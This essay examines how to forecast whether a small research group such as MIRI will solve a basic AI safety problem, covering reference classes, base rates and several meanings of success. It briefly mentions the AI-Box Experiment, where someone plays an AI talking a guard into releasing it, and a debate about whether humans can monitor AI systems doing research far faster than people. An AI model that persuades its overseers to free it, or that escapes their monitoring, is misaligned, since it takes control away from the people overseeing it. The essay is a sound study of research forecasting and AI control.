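# Estimating whether a small group will solve a basic research problem in AI safety, and what the problem's importance has to do with it

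## The dispute over MIRI's chances and what success can mean

Technical safety research develops methods and theory for making AI systems behave as intended, as distinct from work on law and policy. An example would be a proof that a certain program can never disable its own off-switch. Some of it is basic research, which seeks general understanding before anyone has a system to apply it to. In 2013, logicians asked how a program could trust a rewritten version of itself. This was basic research because no program at the time could rewrite itself in a way that mattered.

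People who fund AI safety research, or give their careers to it, have to guess whether it will succeed. This is hardest for a foundational problem, which is a basic research problem that no known method is sure to solve and whose solution other work would build on. Nobody can repeat the attempt many times to see how often it succeeds. There are few comparable past cases, and those are open to dispute. The people who understand the problem best are also often the ones asking for funding.

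Forecasters have two broad approaches, the inside view and the outside view. A doctoral student who plans three chapters at six months each, and so expects to finish in eighteen months, is taking the inside view, because she forecasts from the details of her own case. She could instead take the outside view and forecast from how similar cases turned out, for example by looking up how long the last fifty students in her department took. Those fifty students are her reference class, the set of past cases she treats as similar to her own. The base rate is the share of cases in that class that had the outcome in question. If ten of the fifty finished within eighteen months, the base rate is 20 percent.

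In 2013 an argument broke out over a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a "medium" probability of success. MIRI, a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, did mathematical research on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He called the goal Friendly AI, meaning a system more capable than people that reliably has good effects on them. Much of the argument depended on what "success" meant, and the participants used the word for at least four different things.

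### The exchange on LessWrong

Peter Hurford (2013) raised the question on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky had founded. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, he asked what the estimate was based on and how MIRI defined success. He had read the institute's standard papers and thought he might have missed something. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, explained further down the page that Hurford was comparing the institute with other places to donate, including career-advice groups, charity evaluators and funds that would hold the money until better projects turned up.

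"Medium" meant well below an even chance. The word seems to come from older LessWrong arguments about whether to act on minuscule chances of enormous gains, a style of reasoning that Yudkowsky opposed. In those arguments, a chance of 1 or 10 percent counted as medium. Shulman used 10 percent as his working figure.

The first answer, from a commenter writing on MIRI's behalf, was that the work was neglected. The commenter was almost certainly Yudkowsky, to judge by how others replied. He said that the estimate came from taking the world at face value, and that nobody else appeared to be doing similar work or to care enough to start. Only MIRI was running workshops on questions such as "tiling", roughly how an agent can build or become a successor that it has good reason to trust. The work was probably serial, with each result depending on the one before, so an early start was very valuable.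 He defined success as actually constructing a Friendly AI, but then loosened the definition considerably. He would not consider his life wasted if other people picked up MIRI's work after the institute had closed, or if a true history of the future would show that MIRI had mattered.

Another commenter in Hurford's thread objected to the argument from neglect. If nobody else is working on a problem, that is very good evidence that nobody else will solve it first and make the effort redundant. But it has no bearing on whether anyone can solve the problem, and it is weak evidence that MIRI had overestimated the problem, since other people may have good reason to ignore it. The objection is sound, so the original answer supports much less than "medium".

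A pseudonymous commenter, apparently Furcas, objected more bluntly that neglect of the problem did not raise the probability of success from very low to medium. Yudkowsky replied by asking why anyone would doubt that paying for workshops and then for researchers would bring progress if this were a regular maths problem and not a world-shakingly important one. He then made the accusation central to the whole dispute, writing that people who gave a very low estimate "expect it to be difficult to do things because they are important", and that no such rule exists.

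Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter made the charge more carefully. The commenter agreed that the importance of a good result ordinarily lowers the odds of achieving it, but only because importance implies "already-well-tugged ropes". An important problem usually attracts many able people. If they have worked on it for decades without success, it is probably hard, and one more team is unlikely to change much. Where few people have tried, as in MIRI's case, the importance of the result gives no further reason for doubt. So the commenter asked why anyone should be more sceptical of this than of any other basic research on an important problem. Importance might still count against a problem in some other way, but the sceptics in the thread mostly did not need that argument, because they had other reasons for doubt.

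Furcas eventually asked Yudkowsky why he thought the odds were not low, if he did. Yudkowsky answered that people sometimes do the impossible and that he did not know how to estimate the probability of that. He cited two feats of his own. In the AI-Box Experiment, he had played an AI trying to talk a human guard into letting it out. He had also written hugely popular Harry Potter fan fiction and used it to recruit Mathematical Olympiad medallists. He added that one could work out the probability of success after succeeding. As an answer to Hurford, this comes close to conceding that "medium" was not based on a calculation. Shulman's description was kinder but compatible with that. He said Yudkowsky had published many of his arguments for his estimates but no detailed explanation of the estimates themselves.

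Yudkowsky called his attitude "heroic epistemology" and contrasted it with that of people who consult a reference class and conclude that nobody should try to stand out from it. He returned to the dispute in *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an invented dialogue, mostly written in 2014, whose first part is about outperforming and the outside view. In the original thread, Shulman answered that he was happy to use evidence about particular people as well as statistics, but that MIRI was asking for money and time from others, who needed some estimate of its chances to compare it with their alternatives. Yudkowsky denied this, saying they could ask which course of action attacked the hardest part of the problem without putting an absolute number on any of them. That may well be a good rule for a researcher choosing what to work on, but it is less useful to a donor in Hurford's position, whose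 options included some that did not address the hardest part at all and might still have done more good.

### What the sceptics argued

Furcas's first reason was that progress is not the same as success. Furcas wrote of "not assigning a low probability to progress", only to success, and considered progress relevant only so far as it made success more likely. This considerably weakens the accusation of backward reasoning, because Yudkowsky had asked why anyone would doubt that funded researchers would make progress, which Furcas did not doubt.

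The second reason was a race with researchers elsewhere. They were trying to build an AI that could improve itself, whether or not it was safe, which Furcas saw as an easier problem. If they finished first, being 80 percent of the way to a safe design would be worth nothing. The forecast therefore differs from one about a maths problem, where a proof is as good in 2060 as in 2030.

The commenter who replied to the rope argument gave examples from computing and mathematics of practice getting ahead of theory. He doubted that Friendly AI would arrive before the unfriendly kind for the same reason that he doubted anyone would prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow always have solutions before engineers could simulate large flows directly. The world economy already depended on encryption that nobody had proved secure. Somebody had only recently produced a provably correct compiler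 for the C programming language, and in doing so had exposed bugs in the industry's standard compilers. Many more people were working on how to write even simple high-performance software without exploitable bugs, which he regarded as a prerequisite for Friendly AI, and they had not succeeded. He chose these examples and gave no count of how often practice gets ahead of theory. But they do show what distinguishes this problem from ordinary basic research, which seldom has a deadline set by somebody else's engineering, and that distinction has nothing to do with importance.

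Shulman thought the race less hopeless than Furcas did. He argued that if 10 to 50 people can solve AI safety and also build the AI in under fifty years, then 100 to 500 AI systems not far above human level, running 1,200 times as fast as people, should be able to do it in under a month. A large part of the AI research community could also do it in a fraction of the time if it mobilised, which Shulman expected to become more likely as powerful AI came visibly closer. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that the AI systems would probably be better at technical problems than at the philosophical ones he thought safety depended on, so they might speed up AI capability more than safety. If Shulman was right, though, a problem that is easier for a small group is also easier for everyone else, so the small group's success makes less difference.

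His third doubt was about how many separate advances the plan required. In the thread he said that a small MIRI team could persuade him that it was more productive than the rest of the field by producing two developments as big as Judea Pearl's causal networks, a graphical method for reasoning about cause and effect that had changed parts of AI. But these would solve only some of the problems facing a project that means to build a general AI before the rest of the world does, and with a different and much safer architecture. He thought that even a team as productive as von Neumann or Einstein would not have a high probability of success. For example, a project that needs five results, and has an independent and even chance at each, has about a 3 percent chance of getting all five. In practice the chances are seldom independent, because a team good enough to get the first four is more likely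 to get the fifth, so multiplying them can overstate the difficulty.

Yudkowsky replied that the two of them probably disagreed about the size of the job. He did not think Friendly AI was intrinsically huge. He wrote that mainstream AI research was good at huge, straightforward things, but he expected it to fail because it was one or two orders of magnitude less careful than it needed to be and would hit one of many fatal traps. The disagreement matters because a dozen people are badly placed if the obstacle is the volume of work, but much better placed if it is a few results that nobody else is careful enough to look for, in which case counting breakthroughs is the wrong way to estimate their chances. The thread offers no evidence that would settle which it is. Shulman observed that an estimate of MIRI's success depended on many separate judgements, including ones about AI timelines, rival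 researchers, governments and the team's productivity. He said that Yudkowsky's opinions on all of them leaned towards a larger role for himself, and he found that many coincidences hard to believe.

Finally, Shulman distinguished the cause from the organisation. He gave the whole effort to reduce AI risk, in total and over time, a small-to-medium probability of making an astronomical difference. MIRI's expected impact had to be a far smaller part of that, because the institute was tiny beside AI research and governments. AI might also be too far off for its work to be relevant, its approach might turn out to be irrelevant anyway, and other people might later do the same work. Another commenter set out the opposite inference: superintelligence will dramatically affect the future, working on it can change how it unfolds, MIRI is one of the only groups working on it, and therefore MIRI will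 dramatically affect the future. The commenter pointed out that the last step does not follow, because it assumes that whatever anyone does in the area has a controlled effect.

Even so, Shulman did not oppose MIRI. He thought its existence had reduced the risk, though by less than 10 percent. He noted that most laboratories working on malaria vaccines will not invent one but can still be worth funding. He estimated that a 10 percent chance of averting an existential catastrophe would be worth trillions of dollars, so a smaller chance could still justify support.

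### What MIRI was trying to do

Furcas and Shulman were guessing at the chances of a plan that MIRI explained in more detail a little later, in a discussion in October 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting because he and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later head of the AI company Anthropic) kept agreeing that MIRI's strategy was bad, and he had realised that he did not really know what it was. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, spoke for the institute.

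Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". The strategy was to gather people who could map all the theoretical problems between the present and a Friendly AI, and to find the money to pay them. The main tactic was to hold workshops. Muehlhauser gave the example of Paul Christiano, who was developing a result on probabilistic metamathematics from a November 2012 workshop and had just presented it at Harvard.

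Muehlhauser had a wider range of reasons. He agreed that somebody had to start on the technical work because no one else would. But he also expected it to teach MIRI things about strategy that nobody could learn by reflection alone, to attract exceptionally able people who could then think about strategy too, and to win more attention from universities than strategic research did. The programme could bring these last three benefits even if nobody solved the problem.

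Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly aim to build its own Friendly AI or to produce results for anyone to use, whether the technical problems it had chosen would add value in either case, and whether it was reaching the right people. On the first question, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching some AI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its system safe. The project did not have to be MIRI's own, he said, but it would have to have taken safety far more seriously from the start than any existing project did.

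Steinhardt doubted that last requirement. He thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later they can add it to a system under construction. If builders design for safety from the start, safety researchers need to do less technical work but much more persuading. He also doubted that AI researchers generally accepted reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem, or that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei asked whether it would already be unsafe to include a good visual system that Google had built by statistical learning, if nobody could say exactly what went on inside it. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to include it, as long as the algorithm itself was well understood and made no policy decisions. He worried about components that choose actions, especially those that choose how the system changes itself, because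 a single error there could permanently distort the system's purpose.

They also disagreed about what kind of assurance would count. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them, but only for what they actually guaranteed. A real-world trial that follows ten thousand simulated ones is not drawn from the same distribution, and he thought superintelligence would change conditions that no earlier test could have varied. He argued that anyone with a real 90 percent guarantee should be able to raise it to 99.99999 percent with a little more effort, but he did not believe testing could get as far as 90. Muehlhauser saw testing as one method to use along with proofs of particular properties and redundant hardware, as engineers do for a Mars probe.

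These disagreements change what people are forecasting. On Yudkowsky's account, a solution has to hold in conditions that nobody has tested, and developers have to adopt it at the very start of a project. On Steinhardt's account, a method could arrive late and still help, though it would then have to do more. Two people could therefore agree completely about MIRI's talent and still give very different odds that it would "solve the problem".

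### Four meanings of success

A hypothetical project shows how much the meanings of success can differ. Four mathematicians have ten years of funding to find out how a program that rewrites itself can guarantee that each new version keeps the original goal. A forecaster with no bias against them might give these odds.

| Meaning of success | What would count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the problem | The group proves at least one theorem that other specialists go on to use | 90% |
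| A full solution | The group finds a method that works for the programs people actually build | 10% |
| A solution used in time | Developers adopt the group's method before they release a dangerous system | 3% |
| A counterfactual contribution | Developers have an adequate method in time, and would not have had one without the group | 1% |

The third figure follows if developers would adopt a finished method in time in three cases out of ten. The fourth follows if, in two-thirds of those cases, another team would have supplied something adequate anyway. The forecast is neither hostile nor inconsistent, even though its figures run from 90 percent to 1 percent.

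Counterfactual contribution is the difference a group makes compared with what would have happened without it, so it is a subtraction:

contribution = P(adequate method in use in time, with the group) − P(adequate method in use in time, without the group)

If the rest of the world had a 20 percent chance by itself, the group raises it to 21 percent, a contribution of one percentage point. If other teams' success were unrelated to the group's, they would also solve the problem in only a fifth of the cases that make up the group's 3 percent chance, and the group would contribute 2.4 points. But Shulman's argument about mobilising the field also applies on this smaller scale. A problem that four people can finish in ten years is probably one of the easier ones, which other teams are also more likely to solve, so the group's contribution is probably smaller than 2.4 points.

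The last figure can also change for reasons unrelated to a full solution. Kawoomba, a commenter in Hurford's thread, argued that MIRI would have been valuable even if it only drew attention to the problem, or brought better-placed people to it a couple of years sooner. If the four mathematicians' partial results raise everyone else's chance from 20 to 21 percent, their contribution doubles. Their contribution can also be negative. One participant objected that MIRI's current topics, such as decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty, were steps towards both building powerful AI and making it safe, and so might bring dangerous systems sooner. If that cut the others' chance from 20 to 18 percent, the group would do net harm even if it kept publishing good theorems.

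Once the meanings of success are separated, much of the 2013 argument looks like people answering different questions. Yudkowsky's comparison with a regular maths problem is persuasive about progress. But his stated definition of success, constructing a Friendly AI, requires a full solution and somebody to build it. Furcas was estimating whether a solution would come in time. Shulman said he was measuring the difference MIRI made to existential risk, and Kawoomba noticed that the two of them had been using different thresholds for "valuable".

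The dispute also mixed estimates that assumed a good future with estimates that did not. Someone asked Furcas how likely MIRI was to have been valuable given that the future turned out well, and Furcas, who expected doom, said more than 10 percent and maybe 50. Even the higher figure can imply a small overall chance. If civilisation has a 2 percent chance of surviving, and there is a 50 percent chance that MIRI made the difference if civilisation survives, MIRI's overall chance is 1 percent. Another commenter put MIRI's chances at about 10 percent and linked to a prediction that turned out to be about whether humanity would still exist in a hundred years. As someone pointed out, humanity could survive because superhuman AI proved impossible to build, with MIRI having achieved nothing. MIRI's mission statement made the same confusion easy. The institute existed to ensure that smarter-than-human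 intelligence had a positive impact, but a positive impact that came about without MIRI's help would not show that the institute had succeeded.

Hurford's choice as a donor depended on the counterfactual contribution. Records of past research mostly cover the first two meanings of success, because historians and mathematicians note who proved what and when, but much more rarely what would have happened without a particular group. A base rate for solved problems is therefore at best an estimate for the second row of the table, and a forecaster still has to estimate the steps from there to the fourth.

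## Choosing a reference class for a basic research problem

A forecaster who wants a base rate for full solutions first has to decide which past problems to count. Any problem belongs to many classes, which can have very different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

The doctoral student from the earlier example, with her base rate of 20 percent, runs into this problem when she looks more closely at the last fifty students. Suppose that twelve of them worked on theory and six of those finished within eighteen months. Another eight taught alongside their research, and none of those finished in time. She does both, so her chance of finishing in time is 20, 50 or 0 percent, depending on which of three true descriptions she uses. A common rule, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The narrowest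 class here is theorists who also teach, but none of the fifty students belonged to it.

Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that almost everyone who uses probabilities has this difficulty. Philosophers had mostly treated it as a fault in frequentism, the theory that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek found it in versions of the main rival theories too, including some that treat probability as a person's degree of belief. He thought the versions that escape it were too empty to guide decisions. In his view, part of the problem goes away once people accept that every probability depends on a condition. The student's chance given that she is a theorist and her chance given that she teaches are different quantities, so they don't conflict. But she still has to decide which one to plan around, and Hájek conceded that this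 part of the problem remains.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many forecasts at once, though no such tool can solve it for an individual case. For example, a hospital that predicts recovery for ten thousand patients can check whether its predictions are right on average for each large group, such as smokers or people over seventy, and correct them where they are not. Nobody can do this for basic research problems in AI safety, because there are too few of them and most have no outcome yet.

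### One problem in four classes

In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, participants compared MIRI's work with at least four kinds of past work. Each fits the problem of how a self-rewriting program can guarantee that every new version keeps the original goal.

Yudkowsky compared MIRI's research with a regular maths problem. A solution would probably include a theorem whose proof other mathematicians could check, so a funded team could expect to make progress and know when it had finished. Wei Dai thought the real problem was philosophical. Before anyone can prove that a program keeps its goal, someone has to decide what it means to have a goal, and what counts as keeping it when the program's picture of the world changes. Philosophers have long argued about such questions without agreeing.

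The problem also looks like engineering, since somebody eventually has to build a working program. Engineers usually improve a design by testing one version after another, and more money and staff usually help. Finally, the commenter who asked why anyone should be more sceptical of MIRI than of other basic research was grouping the problem with most of science. That class is so broad that its base rate would depend heavily on which projects we counted.

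The same difficulty came up in the thread over whether MIRI might do harm. Wei Dai worried that its work would bring dangerous AI sooner. When Yudkowsky said he was unconvinced, Wei Dai answered that every researcher building artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) is just as unconvinced that their own work will do so. Yudkowsky replied that on one obvious outside view those researchers would be right, because scientific research rarely backfires completely, and that he had needed years to accept AI as an exception. Someone else objected to grouping a person who works explicitly on benevolence with people who expect it to come about without such work. Given the same facts about MIRI, its research therefore looked harmless when classed as science but dangerous when classed as AI development.

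Wei Dai said he had mentioned AGI researchers only to show that their confidence is weak evidence. He usually put Yudkowsky in the reference class of philosophers who think they have the right answer to a philosophical problem. He said that virtually all of their answers turn out to be wrong or at least incomplete.

### The argument from the history of philosophy

Wei Dai expanded that remark into a post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (Wei Dai, 2013), where FAI stands for Friendly AI. He started from Shulman's view that a good team would adopt "very high standards of proof" and recognise its own limits and biases. Shulman thought a main reason to organise a small team was to have one that could stop and abandon any design it could not show to be safe.

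Wei Dai argued that such a team, if it kept to its high standards, would predictably find that it could not meet them and have to stop. Anyone who designs a Friendly AI makes philosophical assumptions, some of them without noticing, and many of these could become fixed forever as principles that govern the world, whether the designers liked it or not. Philosophers have made much progress, but they have solved virtually no significant problem so fully that they agree on the answer. On the outside view, then, a team is very unlikely to have complete and correct solutions to a whole range of philosophical problems. Wei Dai asked why anyone would aim for an outcome that people could already foresee.

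He feared that Yudkowsky would solve a problem incorrectly while thinking he had solved it correctly. He was not predicting a lack of progress. He told Yudkowsky that, leaving aside the risk of bringing AI sooner, he would have wanted MIRI to try if the only risk had been failing to solve a problem and wasting donors' money.

Wei Dai's examples were Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction. In Bayesian decision theory, a reasoner assigns probabilities to what might be true, revises them as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the best expected result. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Another commenter had apparently cited the two as signs of philosophical progress. Wei Dai answered that both had looked really good but turned out to be incomplete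 or not quite right. Standard Bayesian theory, for instance, assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The originators had not noticed the problems that other people found later. If MIRI's team came up with ideas as good as these, he did not see how it could become confident that they were final.

One commenter replied that the record of philosophy suffers from a selection effect, meaning that the cases we can see aren't a fair sample. Once people solve a philosophical problem, they usually stop calling it philosophy. Galileo, Descartes and Newton thought of themselves as working in philosophy, but people now classify their results as astronomy, mathematics and physics. The problems still called philosophy are mostly unsolved, so its low success rate is partly a result of how people define the field.

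Another commenter quoted the philosopher David Chalmers on a 2009 survey of around 1,000 professional philosophers. Their opinions on thirty important questions typically split somewhere between 50–50 and 70–30, leaving out agnostic and intermediate answers. Chalmers recognized that today's big questions might be big because they are unanswered. He said that avoiding this selection effect would take surveys from 1611, 1711, 1811 and so on, asking philosophers what the big questions were and what the answers were, with parallel surveys in mathematics and the sciences. He predicted that philosophers would turn out to have converged much less on the big questions of the past than mathematicians and scientists had. His design is the right one, but nobody has the surveys, so the prediction is untested.

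Wei Dai argued that the problems that turned out to be easier and left philosophy were generally ones whose answers people could verify, by checking a proof or running an experiment. He did not think the philosophical problems in Friendly AI were like that, so he left the solved problems out of his reference class. A commenter replied that we cannot generally tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy. For example, cognitive science would be even harder than it is if the brain were only a conduit for the soul. Both have a point, because we can see whether a method of checking answers exists today but not whether one will exist in twenty years, and inventing that method may be most of the work of solving the problem.

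Yudkowsky argued that hard philosophical problems are not hard in the way that predicting a protein's structure is. He expected the real answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up the confusion. Wei Dai did not see what the length of an answer had to do with the difficulty of finding it. P versus NP, a famous open question in computing, is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The answer is yes or no, but it is still very hard to find. He thought mathematicians could at least justify their answer with a proof, while people can only grow slowly more confident in a philosophical answer as they keep trying and failing to find flaws in it.

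Yudkowsky also said that philosophers who disagree about free will were not in his reference class, because he would never approach a problem the way they do. He did take one philosopher, Gary Drescher, seriously. If he had found that Drescher had solved free will the same way he had, and had then spent decades on another problem using the methods Yudkowsky planned to use, he would have been nervous, even with a sample of one. Wei Dai asked about others who had independently reached Yudkowsky's answers, including Dai himself on decision theory. He added that when he last talked with Drescher, Drescher was not convinced of one of the central ideas behind their shared approach. Differences in method are a fair reason to narrow a reference class, but a class of one has no useful base rate, and if Yudkowsky decides who counts as similar to him, he can exclude almost any failure.

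Paul Christiano, whose workshop result MIRI had cited as a success, doubted that the problem belonged with philosophy. He thought people could build machines that pursue what we would pursue if we had thought for longer, or that leave their owners in control and able to make further choices. He saw whether a machine does this as mostly an empirical question, though a hard one to test. He argued that there are usually many ways to achieve something, and that they are unlikely to all depend on the same impossible step unless there is a strong reason. He asked for one example of a hard philosophical problem that people must solve before AI reaches human level.

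Wei Dai could not name one problem that applied to every design, because he thought each would have its own. He suggested defining "thought longer" or "remain in control" as an example, since an AI inevitably influences people's options and choices. He did not find empirical questions reassuring either. Finding every security hole in a program is empirical but hard to test, and he saw little reason for optimism there. Christiano replied that people can achieve something without formally defining it, and that intuition plus a few unrepresentative examples could not support so much confidence.

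Christiano's reply is the most damaging because he questions whether philosophy's record applies, rather than the record itself. Wei Dai's conclusion holds for a design that fixes philosophical answers permanently and has to be right about them from the start, which is close to the design Yudkowsky had in mind. A forecaster who expects people to be able to correct a system later has much less reason to use philosophy as the reference class.

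### Whether control is an engineering problem

Wei Dai had already raised the question of classification with Shulman in Hurford's thread. Christiano and Shulman had started using the term "AI control problems" where MIRI used "Friendly AI". Wei Dai pointed out that control is not the same as safety, since a person can have perfect control of an AI and still be extremely dangerous. But he was mainly worried that the word "control" would distort forecasts by suggesting a class of engineering problems, such as aircraft flight control, that people solve in increments. He accepted that the work would include a lot of engineering, but thought most of the difficulty was philosophical. People who heard "control" might therefore underestimate the problem, or overestimate how much they could speed up the work by dividing it among more people and spending more money.

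Shulman defended the term "control" partly for convenience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using it in a forthcoming book, and "Friendliness" sounded silly. "Safe" could describe a system harmless only because it could do very little. "Control" also separated the issues AI raises from the older question of what society should do in the long run. Another participant doubted that anyone could separate them, because society can tolerate not knowing the answer to the older question only until some change threatens to lock one in.

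Shulman thought people could divide the work among many restrained copies of an AI, none extraordinarily capable, each doing small tasks that people could check. One copy might find a machine-checkable proof of a lemma. Another might predict how useful a researcher would find each of ten papers, and the researcher would then read one at random to check the prediction. People could chain such tasks together and have the systems check one another. If the systems were weak at philosophy, their technical skill could still help people build others that were better at it, or make a working emulation of a human brain.

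Shulman had suggested that accurately predicting human philosophical judgements would be close enough to solving the problems. Wei Dai was not persuaded, and thought a system with enough general intelligence to do that would very likely be far beyond people in other fields too, and so highly dangerous. Wei Dai also objected that if the systems did fifty years of work in a month, people could monitor only a tiny part of it. Shulman had not claimed that the plan was free of risk, and he agreed that a large gap between technical and philosophical ability would make things worse.

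Their disagreement depends on whether anyone can break the problem into parts and check each part separately. A lemma can clearly be checked this way, but a judgement about what people would value after long reflection may not be, because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. If most of the work is like the lemma, the record of engineering is relevant, and more resources should help. Choosing the term "control" or "Friendly AI" can easily lead people to assume an answer, though it doesn't settle the question.

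### Yudkowsky's objection to reference classes

Yudkowsky thought the exercise was misguided. He complained in the thread that people who reason from reference classes cannot tell "the possible impossible" from the truly impossible. He said that any even-handed rule he knew of that would exclude humanity's survival would also have excluded Google and Apple, if the same people had applied it. He used the term "hero license" for the permission that such people seem to demand.

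Great achievements are rare in nearly any reference class that contains them, so a low base rate shows only that success would be unusual. This is a good objection to using a reference class to conclude that a particular attempt will fail. But a forecaster who gives a project a 1 in 1,000 chance has not ruled out success. If 5,000 projects each have that chance, about five should succeed.

Shulman answered that forecasters can refine a reference class by adding data. They can begin with the success rates of start-ups, then add the founders' experience and the judgements of the best venture capitalists. He estimated that this would have given Apple a medium chance of doing well and perhaps a 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 chance of enormous success. Google's founders had characteristics that predict success, and they committed themselves heavily only after they had an algorithm with high commercial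 value. He argued that facts about a person can narrow the reference class for individual careers in the same way. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked Google and Apple after they had succeeded.

Narrowing the reference class works much better for companies than for foundational problems, because there are many more companies. Suppose a forecaster has a list of 200 past research problems and wants only those that share three features with the present one. If each feature occurs independently in a quarter of the problems, about three problems will have all of them. With three cases, the only possible base rates are 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent. The forecaster has to choose between a large class of loosely similar problems and a tiny class of closely similar ones, and more data will not help unless it covers more problems.

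Yudkowsky also kept asking Shulman what first result would show that his method was making bad predictions. Shulman proposed that independent AI experts judge the output of MIRI's workshops, as far as possible without knowing whose work it was. If they found the workshops many times more productive than similarly or better qualified researchers, he would say his model was badly wrong. Yudkowsky thought academics were terrible judges of anything that lacked overwhelming evidence, and the two did not settle on a test. Yudkowsky's demand was still reasonable, because someone who draws a forecast from a reference class should be able to name a result that the class makes very unlikely, and should change the forecast if it happens.

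### What people mean by an outside view

The forecasting research that people cite in support of the outside view is mostly about questions unlike those in basic research. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, summarised evidence from the Good Judgment Project, which trained volunteers to predict world events. The project asked trained forecasters to record which parts of their training they used for each prediction, and using "comparison classes", another term for reference classes, was correlated with accuracy. This is some evidence for the outside view, but comparison classes are easiest to use when there are many similar past cases, and those questions may have been easier to predict anyway.

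Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, once urged people to use the outside view far more, but he changed his mind in *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote that the term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people now also used it for extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, correcting a guess for bias, or just noting that an idea sounded like science fiction. He listed one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive among both the things people call outside views and the things they call inside views. His rough impression was that only 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

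Kokotajlo was not against any of these methods, but he complained that people trust the other methods because reference classes have a good reputation. When someone says "On the outside view, this seems unlikely", the claim might rest on a dataset or on the speaker's feeling that the idea is weird, and a listener cannot tell which. He opened the post with somebody's claim that people must use outside views to understand AGI takeoff because no one has seen it happen. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because reference classes work best where people have seen many similar cases.

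Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using the term "outside view" and name the method they mean. A reviewer of his post thought this went too far, arguing that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy" and that it would be enough to ask them what they meant. Kokotajlo found this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept both "outside view" and "inside view" because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Either remedy works for a forecast about a research problem, as long as the forecaster states which cases are in the reference class and how they turned out.

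Yudkowsky suggested a stricter test in response to the post. If the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is drawing an analogy. He thought the experiments that support the outside view had all involved new samples from the same population as the old ones. By this standard, most of the comparisons in 2013 were analogies. Wei Dai had no count of philosophical problems, and the safety of a self-modifying program differs in many ways from a typical question about free will. An analogy can still be informative, but it seldom justifies a precise probability.

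### A way to choose classes openly

Muehlhauser had advised people to use several reference classes, weight them by relevance and, in some cases, adjust the result with an inside view. Wei Dai did not object to this advice but found it hard to apply, and asked readers which other classes to use. The 2013 arguments suggest a way to apply the advice.

A forecaster should start by writing down the exact outcome, such as a full solution by one group within ten years, and the features of the problem that ought to affect it, with a reason for each. The most useful feature to come out of Wei Dai's exchanges is whether anyone can check a proposed answer. It also matters whether people can divide the work, whether anyone has stated the problem precisely, and whether people could correct a mistake after putting the answer to use. The forecaster should leave out how strange the problem sounds, because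 that has no obvious effect on how hard it is.

The next step is to list several classes that share some of these features, before looking up the success rate in any of them. The membership rules should be clear enough for a stranger to apply without knowing the outcomes. It helps to fix the list of problems at a past date, as Chalmers proposed. A forecaster might take every problem that specialists called important and open in 1950, and keep each one in its original class even if people later assigned it to another field.

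The forecaster should look up the base rates only after that, and should report all of them. The table shows how two people might combine the same invented rates for the self-modifying program.

| Class | Base rate | Weight, first forecaster | Weight, second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| Philosophy | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| Engineering | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Other scientific research | 20% | 20% | 15% |
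| Weighted average | | 16.7% | 9.1% |

The two averages are similar even though the forecasters disagree sharply about what kind of problem it is and the base rates run from 1 to 50 percent. Engineering contributes 5 of the first forecaster's 16.7 points, although its weight is only 10 percent. A reader who thinks the engineering comparison is a mistake can remove it and get 13 percent, but only if the forecaster has published the weights.

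Averaging across reference classes is right when the forecaster does not know which class the problem belongs to, but not when the group must solve both a mathematical part and a philosophical part. If the group has a 50 percent chance of solving the mathematical part, and a 10 percent chance of solving the philosophical part once it has done so, its chance of a full solution is 5 percent, while the average of the two figures is 30 percent. Wei Dai thought the problem combined philosophy with a great deal of engineering, so on his view a weighted average would be far too high.

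Some signs suggest that a person picked a reference class for its answer. The clearest is that the person mentions only one class and knew its base rate before choosing it. Another is that the members are famous successes, or famous failures, with no list of the other attempts. The person may also redraw the boundaries whenever somebody raises an awkward case, until the class contains only cases that support the answer. Switching classes between questions is also a sign. Someone who counts MIRI's work as ordinary science when forecasting its success, but as a unique undertaking when others ask about its failures, is probably choosing each class for its answer. If a small change in the membership rules would turn a 5 percent chance into a 40 percent one, the person should say so, even if the original choice was honest.

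## How often open problems and research goals are solved

The two forecasters in the invented example gave mathematics a base rate of 15 percent. Mathematics has the best records of any class, because mathematicians usually know who posed a problem, when, and whether anyone has solved it. The measured rate over ten years, for work without AI, is well below 15 percent.

### Mathematical conjectures

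A conjecture is a statement that somebody thinks is true but nobody has proved. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal described how AI Impacts measured how long conjectures stay open. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. In 2020 the researchers updated the list to show which conjectures had changed status, and published the result.

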